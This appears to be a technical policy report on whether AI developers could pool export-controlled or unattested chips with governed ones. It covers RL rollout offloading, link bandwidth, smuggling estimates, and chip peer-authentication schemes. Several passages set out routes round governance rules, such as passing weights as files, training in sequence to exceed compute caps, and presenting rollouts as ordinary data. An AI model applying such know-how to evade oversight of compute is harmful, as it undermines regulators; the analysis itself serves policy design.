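With mixture-of-experts models, the returned data can be larger than the weight update. Some developers have each generating chip return a record of which experts handled each token in each layer, to keep the training chips consistent with the generating ones. With 46 mixture-of-experts layers, eight experts per token and one byte per choice, this record adds 368 bytes per token. At the maximum length, it would add 99 GB to the returned data per step, far more than a compressed weight update, but returning that much would still require only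 about half a gigabit per second.

### Runs on scattered and mixed hardware

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used a central cluster to train a 32-billion-parameter model while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on a mix of GPUs. Relay servers distributed 62 GB of weights in 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits a second, and the volunteers returned their rollouts as files. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked rollouts for a batch had arrived 22 minutes after each broadcast. Each training step also took about 22 minutes, so the training chips spent little time waiting.

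The team could not trust the volunteers, so it checked a sample of their work by recomputing some of the model's internal values. The check confirms that a chip ran the right model but does not identify the chip. An owner who controls both groups of chips would not even need this check.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from, scoring 78.8% against 76.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test. Kryś and colleagues note that later benchmarking found it worse than its starting model, though the scattered hardware may not be the reason.

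A commercial run by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, provides better evidence. Cursor used reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training cluster uploaded a few gigabytes of compressed changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage at each step. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded these changes and generated rollouts, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Fireworks, which ran the generating side, measured somewhat larger changes in its own setting, averaging 20.3 GiB out of a full 1,024 GiB, according to Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*.

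Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RL over Commodity Networks*, measured how much slow links reduce throughput. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions, over links of 1 to 10 gigabits a second. Sending full weights cut throughput by as much as 90.3% compared with a single site using RDMA, but sending only the changes to the weights cut it by as little as 8.91%. Their scheduler gives slower GPUs smaller batches of tasks, which is much easier than dividing a model's layers across GPUs because each rollout is a separate job.

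The closest test to the two-building case comes from Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They generated rollouts on NVIDIA H800s, Huawei A910Xs and Iluvatar BI-V150s, with each type in its own cluster and a 20-gigabit link between clusters. Only H800s did training. When the system moved an unfinished rollout from one maker's chip to another's, it sent only the text so far and the new chip recomputed everything else, so the different makers' chips didn't need a common communication library.

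Slow chips are also closer to fast ones in generation than in training. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) explains that arithmetic speed limits training, while memory bandwidth limits generation, because a chip has to keep reading the weights from memory as it produces tokens. By specification, the H800 has 10.3 times the arithmetic speed of the BI-V150 but only 4.2 times the memory bandwidth. Compared with the A910X, it has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Specifications are an imperfect guide to generation speed, however. In Li and colleagues' tests with short texts, the BI-V150 generated faster than the A910X, although it has less than half the bandwidth.

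### Stale weights

Most large systems generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time. Both groups of chips would spend much of their time idle if the training chips waited for every rollout to finish and the generating chips then waited for the new weights. Because the two overlap, the training chips update the model using rollouts from a slightly earlier version, whose weights are one or more steps old. Engineers call this delay staleness or policy lag.

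A short delay seems to do little harm. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its reward rose just as it did with no lag. Senghaas and colleagues let the generating chips switch to new weights mid-rollout, and discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions of the weights. Without these updates, each step took more than twice as long.

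How much staleness training can tolerate depends on the method. When Senghaas and colleagues compared two methods at a lag of eight steps, one stayed stable and the other collapsed. More overlap also stops helping at some point. Li and colleagues found that throughput rose as they allowed up to three steps of lag, then fell as they allowed more.

Using staler rollouts allows more time to send weights over a slow link. In the 100-billion-parameter example, four steps take 100 minutes, which is long enough to send a full 200 GB copy at about 270 megabits a second, though the rollouts would then be roughly four to eight steps old. Waiting longer also adds little to the size of a compressed update. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of weights were still unchanged after eight steps.

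### Numerical mismatch

Even with identical weights, the generating and training chips can assign different probabilities to the same token. This matters because many methods weight each token by the ratio

*ρ* = *p_train* / *p_gen*

where *p_gen* is the probability the generating chip gave the token and *p_train* is the probability according to the training chip. If the two are 0.20 and 0.22, the ratio is 1.1, and the training program treats a rounding difference as a change in the model's behaviour.

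The problem also occurs when all the chips are the same. *RLAX* (2025), on reinforcement learning with Google's TPUs, traces it to differences in how the training and generation software divide up sums and combine operations. Using chips from different makers adds another source of error. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) ran the same 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU and found that fewer than one in ten of its raw output values matched exactly. This does not show how large the differences were, and tiny ones may not matter.

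Senghaas and colleagues report that mismatch can crash a run several days in. To prevent this, they ignore tokens whose ratio is outside 0.5 to 5, and drop any rollout that contains a token with a ratio below 0.00001. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another 16-bit format, FP16, greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. In mixture-of-experts models, a small difference can send a token to a different expert, so Cursor had its generating chips report which experts they used, and the training chips used the same ones.

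These remedies are implemented in software and do not depend on who made the generating chip. Whether they are enough for a long run with chips from different makers is less certain. Li and colleagues found nearly identical reward curves for six ways of scheduling rollouts, but over only 30 steps. They excluded one of the six from their mixed-hardware tests, so this comparison probably used only H800s.

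### The share of compute spent on rollouts

Generating rollouts usually uses more chips than updating the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give figures that can be compared with those for INTELLECT-3.

| Run | Training | Generating | Share of chips generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 8 servers | 20 servers | 71% |
| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion parameters | 16 servers | 44 servers | 73% |
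| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 2 servers | 7 servers | 78% |
| Beam | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 82% |

The Beam figures are the largest capacities configured across twelve jobs, so the two numbers may not come from the same job. The share also depends on the task. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, rollouts took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned for longer.

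If all the chips were equally fast, the owner of the 10,000 governed and 3,000 unattested chips would, at Beam's ratio, assign about 10,600 chips to generation and 2,400 to training. All 3,000 unattested chips could generate rollouts, and governed chips would still generate most of the rollouts.

Generation accounts for a smaller share of a run's arithmetic than of its chips and time. Generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, while training on it also takes a backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the training chips used every generated token once, generation would account for about a quarter of the arithmetic. Discarded rollouts raise that share. A cap on arithmetic would therefore miss a smaller share of the run than a cap on chip-hours if neither counted the unattested chips.

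It is harder to establish what share of a model's total training goes to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If generation takes 71% to 82% of the reinforcement learning budget, rollouts would take roughly 14% to 23% of all training. This estimate is very rough because it combines shares of arithmetic with shares of chips and extrapolates from tiny models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than the final run. Unattested chips could do some of that work without any link to the governed cluster.

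### Synthetic data

Generation and training are most separate when the unattested chips produce synthetic data for pretraining. They can run an existing model for months and save the text it generates to disk, and the governed chips can train on the files later. Neither group needs up-to-date weights from the other, so staleness and differences in token probabilities do not arise.

Files of generated data are small by data-centre standards. Before reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 was fine-tuned on about 217 billion tokens, many of them generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1. At four bytes per token, that is less than 1 TB. A trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data would take up 4 TB, which a person could carry between buildings on a portable drive.

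*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the rollouts saved during a run as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. If that approach works for large models, an owner could do a whole reinforcement learning run on unattested chips and pass on the results as text, in the form of saved rollouts.

### Rules that cover only collectives

A rule that allowed governed chips to run collectives only with one another would not prevent an owner from using unattested chips to generate reinforcement learning data. The training chips would comply with the rule throughout, and their attestations would be true. If the rule also covered direct transfers between chips, it could disrupt designs that send weights over the fast network, such as the one described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which sends weights straight from training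 GPUs to generating GPUs by RDMA. But the owner could instead send the weights as files through ordinary storage, as Cursor did with a much larger model than most of the experimental systems used.

A regulator trying to control rollout generation would have to restrict the weights leaving the governed cluster, perhaps by capping outgoing traffic, or account for the text coming in. Both are difficult because developers routinely export weights to serve customers and import text to train on. If records from the governed chips showed how many rollout tokens the chips had trained on, an inspector could still ask which declared chips had generated those tokens. But the count would not include discarded rollouts, and the owner could present some of the rollout text as ordinary training data.

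## How much each kind of unattested chip would add

The value of unattested chips to their owner depends on how fast they are, how much of that speed remains once they share a run with governed chips, and how many of them the owner can get. A simple formula combines the first two. The gain, *G*, is the throughput of the combined cluster divided by the throughput of the governed chips alone:

*G* = 1 + *η* × (Σ speed of unattested chips) / (Σ speed of governed chips)

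Each group's speed is the training speed it reaches on its own, and *η* is the share of the unattested chips' speed that remains after pooling, which means training one model on both groups. If 500 half-speed unattested chips join 1,000 governed ones, the ratio of the unattested group's speed to the governed group's, *r*, is 0.25. With *η* at 0.8, the run is 1.2 times as fast as it would be on the governed chips alone.

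*η* is a harsher measure than mixed-run efficiency because it charges the whole loss to the added chips. If *E* is the mixed-run efficiency, then

*η* = *E* − (1 − *E*) / *r*

At an efficiency of 90%, *η* is 0.8 when the two groups are equally fast and 0.7 when the added group is half as fast as the governed one. It reaches zero when the added group is a ninth as fast. So a small addition is worth making only if it barely slows the rest of the run.

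*η* was at least 0.96 in Hu and colleagues' two-server tests, about 0.7 in the HetCCL (Seoul) tests and about 0.6 in the HetCCL (Peking) tests. The last group of chips that Tang and colleagues added had an *η* of about 0.89 with an enlarged batch and about 0.38 without one. In the badly divided run that Meng and colleagues describe, *η* was negative.

An even split of the batch gives a negative *η* whenever the added chips are too slow. With *N* governed chips and *n* slower unattested ones, the unattested chips set the pace, and the run slows down if

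(speed of an unattested chip) / (speed of a governed chip) < *N* / (*N* + *n*)

For 1,024 governed chips and 512 unattested ones, the threshold is two-thirds.

Fast chips can also slow a run if the connection to them is poor. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested adding chips at distant sites for half of a run's computation. With 25% more chips, ordinary data-parallel training took 7% longer, and with 50% more it took 9% longer. The run finished sooner only when the number of chips quadrupled.

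### A run on 1,024 H100s

Suppose the governed cluster has 1,024 NVIDIA H100s, which can each perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (989 teraflops). Training typically uses only part of this peak, and we assume 40%, or 396 teraflops per chip. The cluster trains the same model as Tang and colleagues, in batches of 4 million tokens. The model has 100 billion weights and a hidden size of 8,192, so each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token.

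Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one step takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁶ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The cluster performs 4.05 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it finishes a step in 5.9 seconds.

The owner then connects 512 unattested chips. If the two groups split the batch, they must exchange 200 GB of 16-bit gradients in each direction at every step. If they split the layers at a single pipeline boundary, activations for 4 million tokens cross one way and their gradients cross the other, about 65 GB each. If each group trains its own copy of the model and they synchronise every 100 steps, 200 GB crosses each way once every 590 seconds, an average of 2.7 gigabits a second (Gbps). The table shows how long these transfers would take over three possible connections.

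| What crosses | One 10 Gbps link | One 400 Gbps link | 64 links of 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, every step | 160 s | 4.0 s | 0.25 s |
| Activations at one pipeline boundary, every step | 52 s | 1.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Weights, every 100 steps | 160 s (1.6 s per step) | 4.0 s (0.04 s per step) | 0.25 s (0.003 s per step) |

If the chips cannot hide *d* seconds of a transfer behind computation, and the governed chips alone take *T* seconds per step, then with a well-balanced division of work

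*G* = *T* / (*T* / (1 + *r*) + *d*)

If the 512 added chips are also H100s, they cut the computing time per step from 5.9 seconds to 3.9, so they are worth adding only if communication that doesn't overlap with computation takes less than 2 seconds. Over one 400 Gbps link, exchanging gradients with no overlap brings the step to 7.9 seconds, which gives the enlarged cluster about 25% less throughput than the governed chips alone. Perfect overlap would raise throughput to nearly 1.5 times that of the governed chips, but each chip's gradient total is final only near the end of the step, when little computation remains to overlap with the exchange. A pipeline suits this link much better because its 1.3 seconds of traffic are spread over the whole step.

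The 64 slower links do much better. They could be one ordinary network card in each of the 64 servers that hold the unattested chips. Together they carry 6,400 Gbps, so even with no overlap the gradients add only a quarter of a second and *G* is 1.41. If the data instead went through host memory, at the 9 GB a second that Ao and colleagues measured on cards of this speed, the exchange would take 0.35 seconds and *G* would still be 1.38. The penalty depends on the combined bandwidth of all the links, so the speed of any single link is a poor guide to it.

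Over the 10 Gbps link, only infrequent synchronisation is practical. The added chips shorten the steps, which raises average traffic to 4.1 Gbps, still well within the link's capacity. If all the chips stop and wait for each exchange, throughput rises by a factor of only 1.07. If they keep training while the weights cross, it rises by the full factor of 1.5, but training on two islands takes more computation to reach the same quality. The trend in Epoch AI's data suggests a penalty of roughly 15%, which reduces the useful gain to a factor of about 1.3.

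These figures carry over to other models more easily than one might expect. The gradients take up two bytes per weight, and a step takes six operations per weight per token, so the size of the model cancels out. For the exchange to keep up with computation, the links must carry

*S* / (3*B*) bytes a second

where *S* is the speed of the whole cluster in operations a second and *B* is the batch in tokens. If all 13,000 chips in the two-building case ran at the speed assumed here, with a batch of 10 million tokens, the buildings would need about 1,400 Gbps between them for ordinary data parallelism.

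The assumption of 40% utilisation is optimistic for many current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 18% to 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300s, in a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Each B300 has a peak of 2,250 teraflops, so it delivered 405 to 473, barely more than each H100 in this example. Low utilisation also makes slow links less of a problem. If the governed H100s ran at 20%, a step would take 11.8 seconds, and every link would have twice as long to carry the same data.

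### Adding 512 chips of each kind

Pooling smuggled H100s with governed ones loses little efficiency except through delay on the links. If the gradients cross the 64 links without overlapping with computation, *η* is about 0.8, and with a pipeline or a shared high-speed network it could approach 1. Chip failures might lower *η* over a long run, because a failed chip stops the others in synchronous training and, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, NVIDIA would not service a smuggled cluster.

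Smuggled chips can also be faster than the governed ones. ChinaTalk puts NVIDIA's B200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so 512 B200s have more total peak compute than the 1,024 governed H100s. If the batch were split evenly across all the chips, the slower governed chips would hold back the run, making it at most 1.5 times as fast as with the governed chips alone. Splitting the batch in proportion to chip speed could make it up to 2.25 times as fast.

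NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, is from an older generation. ChinaTalk's figures imply that it has 0.32 times the speed of an H100. Adding 512 A100s shortens the step by only 0.8 seconds, so a quarter-second exchange that is not overlapped with computation removes about a third of that gain. If the owner gave an equal share of the batch to every chip, the run would fall to less than half its original speed.

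The contribution of Huawei's Ascend 910C is harder to estimate. On paper it is 0.77 times as fast as an H100, by ChinaTalk's figures, and it has 128 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB. But *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a utilisation of 30% for Ascend chips, based on a tuned run that Huawei reported on about 6,000 of them. A 910C at 30% utilisation trains 0.58 times as fast as an H100 at 40%.

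Cunningham's own model implies a much lower figure. In it, an NVIDIA GB300 trains 8 to 10 times as fast as a 910C after accounting for communication, failures and recovery. The GB300's peak speed is roughly two and a half times the H100's. If the two NVIDIA chips lose similar shares of their peak speed to these factors, a 910C trains about a quarter as fast as an H100.

An owner who divided the batch according to the chips' specifications would lose most of the gain. If the 910Cs train at 0.58 times the speed of an H100 but get a share of the batch sized for 0.77, they finish late at every step, and the gain is 1.04 instead of 1.29.

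How much a chip adds also depends on the shape of the model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes a model that Huawei designed for its Ascend chips, explains that the chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and communication bandwidth. Models with wide layers therefore use them better. A model designed for H100s might suit Ascend chips less, though their large memory would help at the front of a pipeline.

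Translation software slows some programs more than others. If it slowed a 910C by 10% to 30%, the gain from adding the chip would be slightly smaller than with software written for it.

Imitating a chip on ordinary CPUs adds almost nothing. Suppose each of 512 servers imitated an H100 at a trillion useful operations a second, a generous assumption for software that has to reproduce another chip's instructions one by one. Together they would add 0.13% to the governed cluster's speed.

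| 512 added chips | Speed compared with a governed H100 | *η* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100 | 1 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.40–1.50 |
| Smuggled B200 | 2.5 | 0.8–1.0 | 2.00–2.25 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.65–0.95 | 1.10–1.15 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.25–0.58 | 0.4–0.95 | 1.05–1.27 |
| Ascend 910C with translated software | 0.18–0.52 | 0.4–0.95 | 1.04–1.25 |
| H100 imitated on CPUs | under 0.003 | any | about 1.001 |

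The ranges for *η* assume wide links and a careful division of work. They come from the link calculations above and from experiments on other pairs of chips, so they are rough, especially for the 910C. The uncertainty about how fast a 910C trains matters at least as much as the uncertainty about *η*.

### How many smuggled chips there are

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same peak 8-bit speed as one H100. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

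Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or overstated allegations and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, then scales the result up for chips that bypass the market. This gives a median of 700,000.

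The two methods agree fairly well, but neither has strong evidence behind it. Two cases make up about 90% of the first count. One is a US indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server maker. The indictment alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion in chips but explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case is press reporting on chips apparently missing from data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The assumed detection rate, with a median of about 25%, is based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their random draws, and acknowledges that this narrows the range and raises the median.

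Other estimates overlap with this one but are not independent of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also estimated that smuggling supplied 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, reaching 452,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's grey-market method also uses several of CNAS's assumptions.

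Customs records are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion in smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a public-records study of diverted chips, concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

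A purchase of 512 chips would not stand out in the smuggling trade. Epoch AI cites one seller who told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another who described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI also estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, so the unattested chips could realistically be faster than the attested ones.

### How many older and Chinese-made chips there are

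According to ChinaTalk, China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 export controls, and then about 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips. Together these amount to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of its figures for legal purchases, ChinaTalk is least certain about the A100 count, because NVIDIA sold that chip worldwide. China also bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's peak speed. The H20's high memory bandwidth makes it better suited to generating rollouts than to training.

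The number of "older" chips worldwide depends on when a governance scheme starts. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025. All of these would count as older if a treaty required features they lack. Their share of total computing power would shrink quickly, though. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, chips sold up to a given date would make up 16% of all computing power sold by two years later, and under 3% by four years later. The number of older chips for inspectors to find would not shrink in the same way.

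Most Chinese-made AI computing power comes from Huawei. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together equal 700,000 H100s based on their specifications. Adding the smaller Chinese makers brings the total to about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. ChinaTalk trusts these counts more than its smuggling estimates because they come largely from company reports, but it is much less sure that the chips perform as specified.

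Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory is the main bottleneck, so the estimate is based on how many chips each source of memory could support. On paper, the 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of what NVIDIA will ship in the same year, or 6% at the high end of the range.

Only part of this output suits training. About half the chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory and are meant for processing users' prompts. Huawei's newest chips are also individually no faster than the 910C. The 950DT, which has better memory, reaches about half the H100's 8-bit speed.

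These chips matter to a governance scheme mostly because many of them are in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is nearly 80 times the governed cluster in the worked example.

### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, there was reason to doubt that Ascend chips could train a leading model. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to NVIDIA chips. In mid-June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips.

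The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Its *LongCat-2.0* describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens using "AI ASIC superpods", over millions of accelerator-days with no rollbacks. The company says the cluster has more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*.

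Cunningham finds the account plausible. At six operations per active weight per token, the run would take about 10²⁵ operations. At 30% utilisation, with allowance for lost time, that is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. The run shows that training at this scale is possible, but its efficiency is unknown because Meituan has not published the actual duration or utilisation.

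Meituan also did not name the chips' maker, as The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes. Cunningham infers that they were something like the Ascend 910B, because Meituan described chips with less memory than an 80 GB H800. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports the common inference that they were 910Cs, which fits the memory description if Meituan counted the two halves of each 910C separately. In that case, the cluster had only about 25,000 complete chips.

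For later stages of training, there is evidence about a specific chip, the Ascend 910C. A team that included Huawei used at least 1,000 of these chips to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team updated all of the model's weights, which requires far more memory and communication than running the model.

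### Pooling or running the chips separately

Meituan's run suggests that an owner with tens of thousands of unattested chips can train a large model without governed ones. An owner with far fewer would take too long using the unattested chips alone. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 286 days on the 1,024 governed H100s in the example. Adding 512 smuggled H100s could shorten it to 190 days, but the smuggled chips alone would take 571 days. The same number of 910Cs alone would take at least two years and eight months, and the same number of A100s about five years.

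Even then, pooling is often a poor use of the chips, because a developer has plenty of other work for them. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's computation. The 512 smuggled H100s supply a third of the owner's total speed, so the other four-fifths of the work could keep them fully occupied. Compared with running them separately, pooling loses the share 1 − *η* of their speed and requires links and extra engineering, but the owner gets the final model sooner.

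Chinese developers mostly seem to use different chips for different jobs. Cunningham says that chips from several makers cannot simply be combined into one tightly synchronised cluster, and expects developers to save large uniform clusters for the main run. The run on 2,432 chips by Tang and colleagues shows that chips from different makers can be mixed, but Cunningham is probably right about what developers would choose if nothing forced them to mix chips.

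A governance rule can change that choice, depending on what it limits. If the rule caps the number of chips an owner may have, every unattested chip adds extra computing power wherever it runs, so the rule gives the owner no special reason to pool. The owner can move experiments and serving to the unattested chips, which frees governed chips for the main run. This may achieve much of the same speed-up without connecting the two groups.

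A limit on cluster size gives the owner a much stronger reason to join clusters. If no single cluster can have enough chips to train a large model in reasonable time, running the clusters separately produces several smaller models instead. Joining them as islands gets around the limit unless the rule counts linked sites as a single cluster. The owner would accept a fairly low *η*, since otherwise they couldn't train the large model at all. The same incentive applies to two governed clusters that are each just under the limit.

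Under a cap on computation per model, unattested chips help by adding operations that nobody counts. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations and the regulator counts only those that governed chips report. With 512 smuggled H100s in the run and *η* near 1, the model will have been trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by the time the governed chips reach the cap. With A100s instead, the total is at most about 1.15 × 10²⁵.

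The owner could also exceed such a cap without pooling the chips, by training in sequence. One group of chips would train the model for a time and save the weights, and the other group would continue from there. The handover is a single file, so link speed hardly matters, and no chip waits for a slower one. The team that post-trained DeepSeek's model on 910Cs relied on this kind of handover, since it started from a model that another developer had already trained. Sequential training takes longer than pooling because only one group works on the model at a time, but the other group is free for other jobs. A cap on computation per model therefore has to count the computation already used to train the weights that a governed chip starts from, as well as the computation done by the chips it communicates with during the run.

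## Making a governed chip refuse an unattested peer

A stricter rule than counting the computation done by connected chips would allow each governed chip to exchange data only with chips that can attest. RDMA cannot enforce this because it gives a chip no information about the device at the other end. The chips would have to authenticate one another before exchanging training data, then encrypt the traffic so that no other device could read it or add to it. Products that protect customers' data already contain most of the parts for this, but the owner of the chips can switch those protections off.

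### Authenticating a peer

Suppose governed chip A is about to exchange data with chip B. A full check has seven steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip gets a private key that never leaves it, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. A and B send each other a new random number.
3. Each chip signs a report that contains the other's random number, measurements of its own firmware and a temporary public key it has just created.
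4. Each chip checks that the other's certificate comes from an accepted maker, that nobody has revoked it, and that the measurements match the reference values.
5. Each chip applies a policy, which might list the permitted peers or limit their number.
6. The chips use their temporary keys to agree on a session key.
7. They encrypt every packet with the session key and attach a tag, which exposes any packet that someone has altered or forged.

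The temporary key in step 3 ties the report to the connection. Without it, a governed chip could supply a valid report for a connection that leads to an unattested chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version for whole clusters. The owner first declares which chips will send data to which. Each chip then looks up its recipients' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside governance service, which can refuse or limit bandwidth and time. Finally, each chip creates one key for everything it sends and encrypts a copy of that key for each approved recipient.

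If any of 10,000 chips might send to any other, giving each chip one sending key requires 10,000 keys, whereas a separate key for each pair would require about 50 million. However, every recipient of a sending key could use it to imitate the sender. To address this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a digest of their recent traffic with their private keys, which recipients do not have.

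### Four governed chips and an unattested fifth

Governed chips A, B, C and D each hold 256 MB of gradients and sum them with a ring all-reduce, in 64 MB chunks. A gives its sending key to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. In the adding rounds, each chip decrypts the chunk it receives, adds its own numbers, encrypts the result with its sending key and passes it on. After three adding rounds and three more to distribute the totals, every chip has the complete sum and has sent 384 MB of encrypted data.

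The owner now tries to insert an unattested chip, E, between D and A. E needs D's key to read the partial sums, and A must accept E's key before it can use what E sends. E has no certificate from an accepted maker, so D withholds its key and A rejects E's. If the owner runs the cable through E anyway, E receives only encrypted data, and A discards E's packets because their tags are wrong. An all-reduce set up for five chips cannot finish, and the training program must restart with four.

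Both refusals are necessary. If D gave E its key but A rejected E's packets, E could not contribute gradients, but it could still receive weights and use them to generate rollouts. If A accepted E's packets but D withheld its key, E could contribute gradients as long as it got the updated weights another way, such as in a file.

The encryption protects data only while it moves between chips. Once the sum is in A's memory, the owner's training program can copy it to the host, which can send it anywhere. Islands that exchange weights through storage never open a connection between a governed and an unattested chip, so the governed chip has no connection to refuse. A peer check therefore affects only runs in which the two kinds of chip exchange data directly.

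### Where the check could sit

| Place | What it can see | Who controls it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication library | All the chips in the run, as the hosts describe them | The owner, who can replace it | Very small for a check at start-up |
| Driver | The local chip and the memory it shares | The owner, though attestation can reveal the version | Very small for a check at start-up |
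| Chip firmware | The chip's own state and its direct connections | The chip maker, through signed updates | Depends on how much traffic the chip encrypts |
| NIC | Traffic between servers, but not the fast links inside them | The NIC maker, though the owner can swap the card | Probably small if the card encrypts in hardware |
| Switch | Traffic from the devices plugged into it | The switch maker and the owner | Small, unless it also has to sum encrypted data |

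O'Gara and colleagues think management software may be the easiest option for a cooperative owner, because it already has detailed information about the cluster. They are unsure whether a regulator could rely on it if the owner is uncooperative. Attestation helps somewhat, since it can reveal a modified driver. But Petrie and Aarne point out that although attested software can show how someone used a machine, it doesn't prevent the owner from running different software that lacks the check.

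Firmware is harder to replace, because the chip checks the maker's signature at start-up and can refuse an old version with a known flaw. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, so a firmware update might add a peer check to some chips already in use. The maker would have to help with the update. Petrie and Aarne also warn that outsiders would struggle to verify firmware on a proprietary chip.

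Petrie and Aarne prefer NICs as the place for a check that could be added to existing servers. All traffic between servers passes through them, the newest handle up to 800 gigabits a second and have encryption hardware, and Amazon already fits its own NICs to NVIDIA's racks. However, a NIC's certificate identifies only the NIC, and a genuine NIC could still have unattested accelerators behind it. Each NIC would therefore also have to authenticate its own accelerators, or the two would have to be sealed in one enclosure.

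A switch is the easiest part to bypass, because the owner can run a cable to a different switch. Encryption conflicts with switches that speed up an all-reduce by summing gradients in transit, as NVIDIA's SHARP does. Such a switch would have to be a governed device too, with keys to decrypt the gradients and encrypt the sum.

Checking identities at the start of a run adds little overhead wherever it is done, but unless later traffic is also protected, the owner could connect a different device after the check. Authenticating a random sample of packets adds less overhead than encrypting everything. If the receiver checks 1% of packets and the sender can't predict which, the chance that 1,000 forged packets all escape detection is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Random authentication stops an unattested chip from contributing gradients but not from reading them.

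### Confidential computing in current products

Lenovo Press describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first accelerator with confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. According to Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers*, the GPU works with a similar feature in the server's CPU, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. TDX and SEV isolate a virtual machine so that even the physical server's administrator cannot read its memory.

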